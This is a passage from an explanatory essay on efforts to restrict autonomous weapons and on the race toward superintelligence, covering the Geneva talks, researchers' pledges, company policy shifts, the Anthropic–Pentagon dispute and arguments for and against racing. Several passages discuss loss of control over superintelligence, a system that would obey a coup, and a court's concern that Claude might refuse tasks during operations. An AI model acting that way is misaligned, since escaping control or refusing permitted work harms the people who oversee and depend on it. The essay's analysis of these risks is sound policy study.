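At the same summit the United States presented a political declaration of its own, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024. They promised to keep their military AI compliant with international law, to have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, to train its operators, and to be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's 2012 directive. The declaration doesn't ban any weapons, and Russia and China have not endorsed it. The first version also contained the promise of human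 control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed it before opening the declaration to other states in November 2023.

Interest in even these promises has fallen. About 60 states endorsed the document from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not, Reuters reported. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. The refusals are more discouraging because the texts were voluntary and had no inspections, so a state gave up little by signing.

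### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The CCW members responded the following month by giving their experts until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts were to write parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls*, the campaign suspected that some states wanted the long mandate to keep the General Assembly from acting.

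The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it session by session. By September 2025, 42 states were willing to use it as the basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 were, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership.

The experts adopted the text early on 5 September 2026. It describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening it before it was adopted. The changes removed references to design and development, to ethics, and to all law other than humanitarian law, along with the words predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

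The cuts to development and traceability matter more than the others. A rule that doesn't mention development lets a state build and stockpile a weapon until war begins, and the security dilemma arises from what neighbours stockpile. A traceability requirement would have helped investigators find out whether a person or the software had chosen a target, which nobody could establish in the Libya case.

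The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument, Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Early on Saturday 21 November, members agreed to two more years of work. Experts are to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which may or may not be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

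Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said it amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The mandate's wording goes further than in 2023, since the experts are now to write an instrument and not just elements of one. The United States got much less time than the five years it had asked for, and no guarantee that the result will be non-binding. But the members still decide by consensus, so the same three states can refuse again in 2028, and by then the weapons will probably be more common and harder to give up.

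### What the campaign and the Red Cross ask for now

The 2015 open letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The ICRC now writes that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons". It would prohibit weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of targets and where, for how long and on what scale armies may use them. Stop Killer Robots also wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people, and it worries that the Geneva talks are focusing on legal compliance at the expense of the broader idea of meaningful human control.

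This is narrower than the 2015 request because an army could still use, within limits, a drone that hunts for tanks by itself, even though tanks have people in them. It is also wider, because states would have to give up sentry guns that pick out people, even if they call them defensive. The distinction between vehicles and people fits the war in Ukraine, where the most valuable targets for a homing drone are vehicles. But it has the same weakness as the 2015 request. Software that recognises trucks can be trained to recognise people, and nobody has explained how an inspector would check for this.

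The campaign has also become less committed to the Geneva talks. It points out that under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and a conference open to all states must follow if a majority of members, now 65, agree. The 70 members that were ready to negotiate in September would be enough. But states that support negotiations in speeches may still hesitate to force them on the United States and Russia. Article 8 also provides for states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus, so opponents could claim their veto back.

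The remaining option is a treaty outside the convention, negotiated through the General Assembly or a conference of willing states. Campaigners won a ban on anti-personnel landmines this way. Canada invited states to write it in October 1996, and 122 signed it fourteen months later, without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty could make autonomous weapons shameful to own and close some markets to them. It would do little to stop production by the powers that stay out, which the signatories of the 2015 open letter had feared most. The landmine ban is also a less encouraging model than it was, since several European states that feel threatened by Russia have moved to leave it.

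## 2018–2026: what the signatories and their companies did about military work

Even without a treaty, armies might struggle to get autonomous weapons if the people able to build them refused. In the 2015 open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, the signatories wrote that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, have "no interest" in building weapons, but they gave no evidence that their colleagues felt this way. Even if they were right, a willing minority can build a weapon, and a government that one company turns down can go to another.

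### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 Gizmodo reported that Google was supplying software for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for sorting drone footage. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review, but in June it told staff it would let the contract lapse in 2019.

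Pichai also published a set of AI principles that month. He promised that Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The employees had asked for more than the 2015 signatories did, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon. People looked at what the software found and decided what to do about it. The protest worked partly because good engineers were hard to replace and the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million. The Pentagon didn't lose much either, because it turned to other contractors, including Palantir, whose Maven software now helps American officers choose targets. By 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract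 to about $1.3 billion.

### The 2018 pledge

In April 2018 Toby Walsh organised a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened an AI laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. More than 50 researchers said they would not visit or work with the university until it promised not to develop weapons without meaningful human control. KAIST's president made the promise, and the researchers called off the boycott within days. This is probably the best example of AI researchers acting the way the open letter's signatories said chemists do. It helped that KAIST, unlike an arms company, depended on the researchers' goodwill.

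In 2018, Walsh and the Future of Life Institute asked people to sign the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*, promising to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using such weapons. The pledge also warns that "the unilateral actions of a single group" could too easily start an arms race, whereas the 2015 warning was about a major military power.

Conn's *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reported that more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge when the institute announced it in Stockholm on 18 July. They included Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Google DeepMind. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018) reported that all three of DeepMind's founders had signed. Conn did not name DeepMind's owner, Google, among the organisations.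 By August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures, about 15% as many as the open letter, which required no personal commitment from its signatories.

Conn explained that the pledge does not cover drones under human control, or autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could therefore build a drone that hunts other drones. The pledge is less clear about whether a company "supports" autonomous weapons by selling an army a general-purpose language model that somebody else connects to a weapon. That question hardly mattered in 2018, but it became the main one once armies wanted such models. Nobody monitors the pledge, and the only penalty for breaking it is embarrassment.

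### What researchers told surveys

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered three kinds of work for the researcher's own country: lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance technology for intelligence agencies, and algorithms that plan military storage and transport. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on the weapons, were less opposed to surveillance, and were least opposed to logistics. Zhang and colleagues asked those who opposed a project what they would do if their organisation took it on. The choices included doing nothing, avoiding the project, signing a petition and resigning.

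In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (CSET, 2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in American industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Of the respondents, 38% felt positive about such work, 39% neutral and 24% negative. The researchers had invited several thousand people, so those who replied may not be typical. But CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared this survey with another and found that in both, most technology professionals were willing to work on Pentagon projects, and their feelings varied with what the military would use the work for.

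The open letter's signatories were therefore right that researchers strongly disliked the idea of building autonomous weapons. But many people in industry did not mind working for the military, and much of the software in an autonomous weapon also has uses they would accept. An engineer who improves a drone's ability to recognise trucks may never have to decide whether to work on an autonomous weapon. These surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which probably made military work more acceptable to many people in Europe and America.

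### The companies change their rules

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models, as *The Intercept* reported two days later, but it kept a rule against using them to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said some national security work suited its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. That December it agreed to work with the arms company Anduril on defences against drones, which the 2018 pledge would have allowed. Meta also banned military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

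Google deleted its promise about weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post about the new principles that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that supports national security, among other things. Google still promised to respect international law and human rights.

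Hassabis and Manyika cited the race between states for leadership in AI as a reason to drop a limit on weapons. That doesn't quite follow, because the 2018 promise had left Google free to compete in nearly everything else. A better argument would have been that democracies need good weapons too and somebody has to make them. Many people accept that argument, but the 2015 signatories, including Hassabis, had hoped that nobody would need to use it to defend autonomous weapons.

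Protest had also become less effective. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts, *Time* reported, but it did not do so. A month earlier Google had dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with Israel, so its employees knew they could be fired for protesting.

### The people who warned early

The table covers four leading signatories and Eric Schmidt, who was never part of the campaign but warned early that China might overtake America in AI.

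| Person | Early statement | Later statement or act | Own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Signed the 2015 letter, the 2017 founders' letter and the 2018 pledge | SpaceX announced Starshield, a satellite service for governments (December 2022). His AI company xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (July 2025) | The Starlink network should stay civilian, while the American government owns and controls Starshield (September 2023) |
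| Demis Hassabis | Signed the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge | Co-wrote the post on the principles that replaced Google's weapons promise (February 2025) | Democracies should lead in a global competition over AI (February 2025) |
| Stuart Russell | Had the idea for the 2015 letter and signed the 2018 pledge | Called for a ban again in *Nature* (February 2023) | The war in Ukraine was bringing autonomous weapons closer (February 2023) |
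| Toby Walsh | Helped to organise the 2015 letter | Led the KAIST boycott and helped to organise the pledge (April and July 2018) | Machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies (July 2018) |
| Eric Schmidt | Predicted that China would dominate the AI industry by 2030 (November 2017) | His drone company Swift Beat agreed to supply Ukraine with hundreds of thousands of drones (July 2025) | Russian attacks on Ukrainian apartment blocks made him want to help (2024) |

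The two professors have stayed closest to what they said in 2015. They may have believed it more firmly, but they also had less to lose. A university doesn't usually lose a large contract because a professor opposes autonomous weapons, whereas Hassabis works for a company that competes for government business and Musk owns several such companies.

Nothing in the table clearly breaks the 2018 pledge. Satellites and chatbots are not autonomous weapons, although an army can use both in an attack. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. If the companies helped to build a swarm that chose and attacked people by itself, Musk would be breaking the pledge. He could answer that a person gives the swarm its orders, and the dispute would then be about how specific those orders have to be.

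Schmidt made no such promise, and the American commission he chaired opposed a ban. He started building drones out of sympathy for Ukraine, whereas the 2015 signatories had pictured the builders of autonomous weapons arming dictators and warlords. Some of his drones shoot down the Russian drones that attack Ukrainian cities, work that the pledge also allows. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper warning against a race for superintelligence, so he evidently saw no contradiction between building drones and wanting to restrain other kinds of AI.

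### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

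Limiting AI to "lawful" uses rules out less than it seems to. The Pentagon's directive does not prohibit any particular autonomous weapon, and no treaty specifically bans such weapons. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine these records into a picture of anyone's life, and he thought the law had not caught up with that capability.

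Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly practical. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. (The Trump administration calls the defence department the Department of War.) But he wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable. Someone who had signed the 2018 pledge could not have made that offer, because it means helping to develop the weapons. Amodei refused to sell the models for a use they weren't ready for, and his objection, unlike an objection on principle, would weaken as they improved.

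The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any conditions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", Common Dreams reported. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company. Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. According to the district court, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them.

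Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei noted that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and that night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that even OpenAI later called that deal confusing. The Pentagon confirmed the supply chain label in a letter Anthropic received on 4 March.

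Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised the pledge, responded to the ultimatum in a statement published on 27 February. He wrote that safety and basic rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to turn both of Anthropic's limits into law. What happened to the promises at Google and OpenAI strongly supports his point.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This is further evidence that some researchers care about these limits, though filing a brief is much easier than resigning.

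Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The court found that Anthropic's limits for military users existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through its software or see directly what the Pentagon did with Claude.

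On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the majority saw the case as a dispute over a contract term, not as punishment for Anthropic's opinions about regulation. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This was presumably the incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court had found that incident unimportant because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

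The rulings are compatible because the laws define risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the court found no sign of hostile intent. The law in the Washington case covers "any person", and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

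On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. The California court's order still blocks the broader designation, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts.

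Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said on CNBC that day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions in the district court's account. After the talks collapsed, the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war.

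Anthropic had gone public the day before at a value of almost $2 trillion, so its refusal hadn't ruined it. But a smaller company that depended on military contracts could not easily have taken the same risk. The law today supports chemists who refuse to make chemical weapons, but Anthropic was refusing its own government, and rivals were ready to take its place.

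## 2023–2025: calls to stop the race and calls to win it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its search engine the following February, and Google was hurrying to catch up. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute open letter signed by thousands of people, called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

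### The six-month pause

"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, said that laboratories were caught in "an out-of-control race" to build and release stronger and stronger AI systems, which nobody, including their builders, could understand, predict or reliably control. The signatories feared near-term harms, such as a flood of propaganda and the loss of jobs. They also feared that machines would one day outsmart people and take control from them, a danger Nick Bostrom had warned of in 2014.

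The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", since a laboratory that slowed down alone would mostly help its rivals. If the companies couldn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write common safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", an ambitious goal for that period. The signatories also cited OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and said that point had come.

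The signatories listed human cloning, inherited changes to human genes, eugenics and experiments that make viruses more dangerous as precedents. Most of these are weak comparisons. Human cloning, for example, wasn't earning companies billions, and military leaders didn't expect to lose a war without it. The virus experiments are a better comparison, because the American government stopped funding some of them in 2014 and resumed in 2017 under new rules, which is roughly what the signatories wanted for AI.

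No major laboratory paused. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company kept improving GPT-4. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it said the model did better than GPT-4 on most tests. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected it to stop the companies, and he blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

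The signatories had also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their biggest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after about a decade. Hinton and two of his students had written the 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its competitors. He had not signed the pause letter because he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies before leaving his job. He now said that Google had been careful until Microsoft's chatbot threatened its search business, and that the companies were in a competition that might be impossible to stop. He had once thought AI cleverer than people was 30 to 50 years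 away or more, but no longer did.

Hinton also thought a race in AI might be harder to stop than one in nuclear weapons, because a company or country could work on AI in secret. He hoped that leading scientists would work together on ways to control the technology before anyone made it much more powerful. Giving up his job was better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter would have been, although he was 75 and could afford to leave.

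Four weeks later, Hinton was the first signatory listed on the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The 22-word statement (AIwire, *AI Researchers Issue Warning*, 2023) said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023), including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

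The heads of three competing companies could all sign the sentence because it contains no request and doesn't mention a race. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That was a fair question about the executives, since saying that a product might end humanity also makes it sound powerful. But marketing was a poor explanation for Hinton's signature, because he had just given up his job at one of the companies.

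Dan Hendrycks, who ran the center, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort for AI. Most of that cooperation came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the superpowers had already been racing for well over a decade. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that AI could do catastrophic harm, but the declaration did not oblige any of them to slow down.

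### A prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be developed "safely and controllably", and strong public support for doing so. In the preamble, the organisers were more explicit than before about who was racing, writing that many leading AI companies had the stated goal of building superintelligence within the coming decade.

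More than 700 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The count has since passed 134,000. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the sentence about extinction, but they did not sign this statement, which would have forbidden something their companies were trying to build.

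No government has adopted the prohibition. The signatories did not say who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how scientists could agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it. But they dropped the weakest part of the 2023 letter, its six-month limit, after which companies could have resumed work even if nobody had learned to control the systems.

In 2015, the signatories of the letter on autonomous weapons asked states not to buy a product that most of the signatories were not making. The later statements concern companies, and some of the people who signed in May 2023 were building the systems they warned about. The feared harm had also changed. An autonomous weapon kills because somebody sends it, so a treaty can forbid sending it. The later signatories feared a system that might do harm whatever its owner wanted, so they asked for an end to the development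 itself. This is in one respect easier to check than a ban on autonomous weapons, because training a leading model takes a data centre that satellites can see, while a drone's targeting software fits on a small chip.

### The case for winning

By 2024 other people who took superintelligence just as seriously had come to the opposite conclusion. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length that June in an essay called *Situational Awareness*. Amodei made a milder version in October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The argument has four premises:

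1. The first country to build superintelligence may gain a lead that nobody can overcome.
2. China will not stop because the United States does.
3. No country could check an agreement to stop well enough to rely on it.
4. A country that is far ahead can slow down near the end to make its AI safe, while a country in a close race can't.

If all four are true, the United States and its allies should get as far ahead as they can and stay there.

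Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost about 300 soldiers. He put the coalition's technological advantage at 20 or 30 years, and thought that automated researchers could produce a bigger one within a few years. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his claim that states that have superintelligence would have "complete dominance over those who don't".

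There is little evidence that China is racing, but the premise about China requires only that the possibility cannot be ruled out. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They expect a Chinese superintelligence to end in either lost control or Chinese dominance, which they consider equally bad. A government that cares only about its country's survival will then accept the 10% risk, even though it is a risk to everyone on Earth.

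Aschenbrenner thought a treaty would not hold, because a country that broke it could quickly gain a decisive lead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, give a more general reason in the Perry World House collection. Inspectors can watch nuclear plants because few other buildings look like them. Civilian and military uses of AI often look identical and are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to check compliance. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

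The 2013 model gives some support to the premise about safety, since in that model a leader that knows it is far ahead takes more precautions. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build up a lead and then give up part of it to take such precautions, but a real leader might prefer to keep its lead.

Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, an "entente", to get ahead by developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI for "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined, until even its adversaries were better off accepting. Like Bostrom's proposal to share the profits, the offer could calm a race only if adversaries trusted the winner to keep it. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is unlikely to have reassured Russia, because 1991 is the year the Soviet Union collapsed. By September 2026 he was asking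 rival developers to slow down together.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for AI. It wanted long government contracts for the leading AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Congress had not created such a project by the end of 2025.

*Winning the Race*, President Trump's action plan of July 2025, says that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for fewer regulations, more data centres and more exports of American AI to allies, along with some research on understanding and controlling AI systems. None of this requires a belief in superintelligence, so a person could reject all of Aschenbrenner's premises and still support most of the plan.

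Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues for speed but does not want anyone to dominate. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten it. But competitors have good reasons to hide their progress. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that fast competition is already making companies cut corners on safety and security.

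### Would the winner win?

The political scientist James Fearon, also in the Perry World House collection, rejects the idea that a lead in AI could be decisive. To dominate a nuclear-armed country, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons at once or stop them all in flight, and it could never rehearse either under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or keep its command systems off any network. So Fearon thinks a country with much better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, even one as poor as North Korea. He worries more that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

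If Fearon is right, coming second is survivable and there is much less reason to hurry. His argument is strong if the advantage arrives slowly enough for others to adapt, but weaker if a machine can do things nobody has thought of. In that case, though, nobody can be confident about what the machine would do for its owner.

Tegmark replied to Amodei's essay within days, calling the contest a "suicide race". He expected that nobody could control a superintelligence if companies built one soon, so both sides would lose if either one succeeded, unlike in an arms race. He thought the United States and China could each set binding safety standards for their own companies out of self-interest, as governments do for medicines, without having to trust each other first. The two could then press other countries to follow. People who favour racing mostly accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence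 would be a catastrophe, but they think a good team with enough time could avoid it.

Katzke and Futerman try to avoid this disagreement. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. They then argue that these assumptions are reasons not to race.

If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project to build it as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if its rivals had not noticed the danger, did not know about the project, or thought they might win the race themselves. Rivals who have not noticed the danger are not racing, so the United States would have no reason to race them. A project with enormous data centres would be very hard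 to hide. If China thinks it might win, the race is close, which leaves no time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals that can't steal the research have more reason to bomb the project.

If the same assumption is true, the AI would also be harder to control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for anyone else to catch up, and developers would then have very little time to find out whether their safety methods still worked. Katzke and Futerman say that a loss of control must be more likely, and worse, in the world that advocates of racing describe, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

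They also argue that winning the race could threaten American democracy. A system that could overpower China's army could overpower anybody at home, so the few people controlling it could carry out a coup. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence might obey it. A race makes this danger worse because a government would have to develop the system quickly and in secret, with little oversight from Congress or the public.

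### A trust dilemma

Some people accept all of this and still think that a race is unavoidable, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call that a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the two countries are instead in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The table uses their illustrative numbers, with the American payoff first. (It follows their explanation, because their own table has the payoffs for a lone racer the wrong way round.)

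| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| The United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. That is why Katzke and Futerman say inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

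The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone and wins. If that payoff is 9, p has to be above 50%. If it is more than 10, racing is always better and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would presumably set it much higher than 2, because he expected a careful winner to keep both its safety and its freedom. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often winning such a race would turn out well for the winner than about how states behave.

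Katzke and Futerman are also more hopeful about inspections than Vaynman and Volpe, although they use the same theory. They agree that states can't control AI in general, but think a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They also think inspectors would learn few secrets from it because no economy depends on superintelligence yet. Satellites could find the data centres, and auditors, whistleblowers and devices on the chips could help with the other checks.

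Inspections would work well for a secret government project, but less well for the companies trying to build superintelligence, because their most advanced models are also commercial products that millions of people use. An inspector can see a data centre, but would also have to know when one of these products had become too capable. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that checking gets harder if developers learn to spread training over many sites or need much less computing power.

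*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But their leaders would have to believe that a moratorium was in their country's interest. In the 10% and 20% example, the American government would hold back if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to 5%, but only if it also believed the 10% figure. A president who thinks his own engineers have everything under control will not believe that figure.

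### Sabotage as deterrence

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued that rivals would not let anybody win the race. They were an unlikely group, because Hendrycks had organised the statement on extinction, while Schmidt had chaired the commission that wanted America to compete harder and Wang had declared in an advertisement two months earlier that America must win the "AI War".

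"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country behind in the race would rather stop the leader's project than let it continue. A leader that controlled superintelligence would have the other country at its mercy, and one that lost control of it would endanger everybody. The lagging country's spies can watch the project, and its hackers can spoil a training run or damage the power supply. If that fails, it can hit the data centre with missiles. Since every government can work this out, none should expect to finish a bid for dominance, and so none should start one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

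In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they applied the idea to China, asking how the United States might respond if Beijing were close to AI that could keep improving itself. The idea also applied to the United States, so they opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI, which they thought would alarm China and invite sabotage. To keep the threats from escalating, they wanted governments to say in advance what they would attack and how, and to build data centres away from cities. They still wanted the United States to compete in chips and drones, and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

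Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails, partly because the rules are far less clear. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, and the threat is to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a country has to attack first, based on a guess about what its rival's software will soon be able to do. It risks starting a conflict over an ordinary product if it acts too early, or losing the race if it waits too long.

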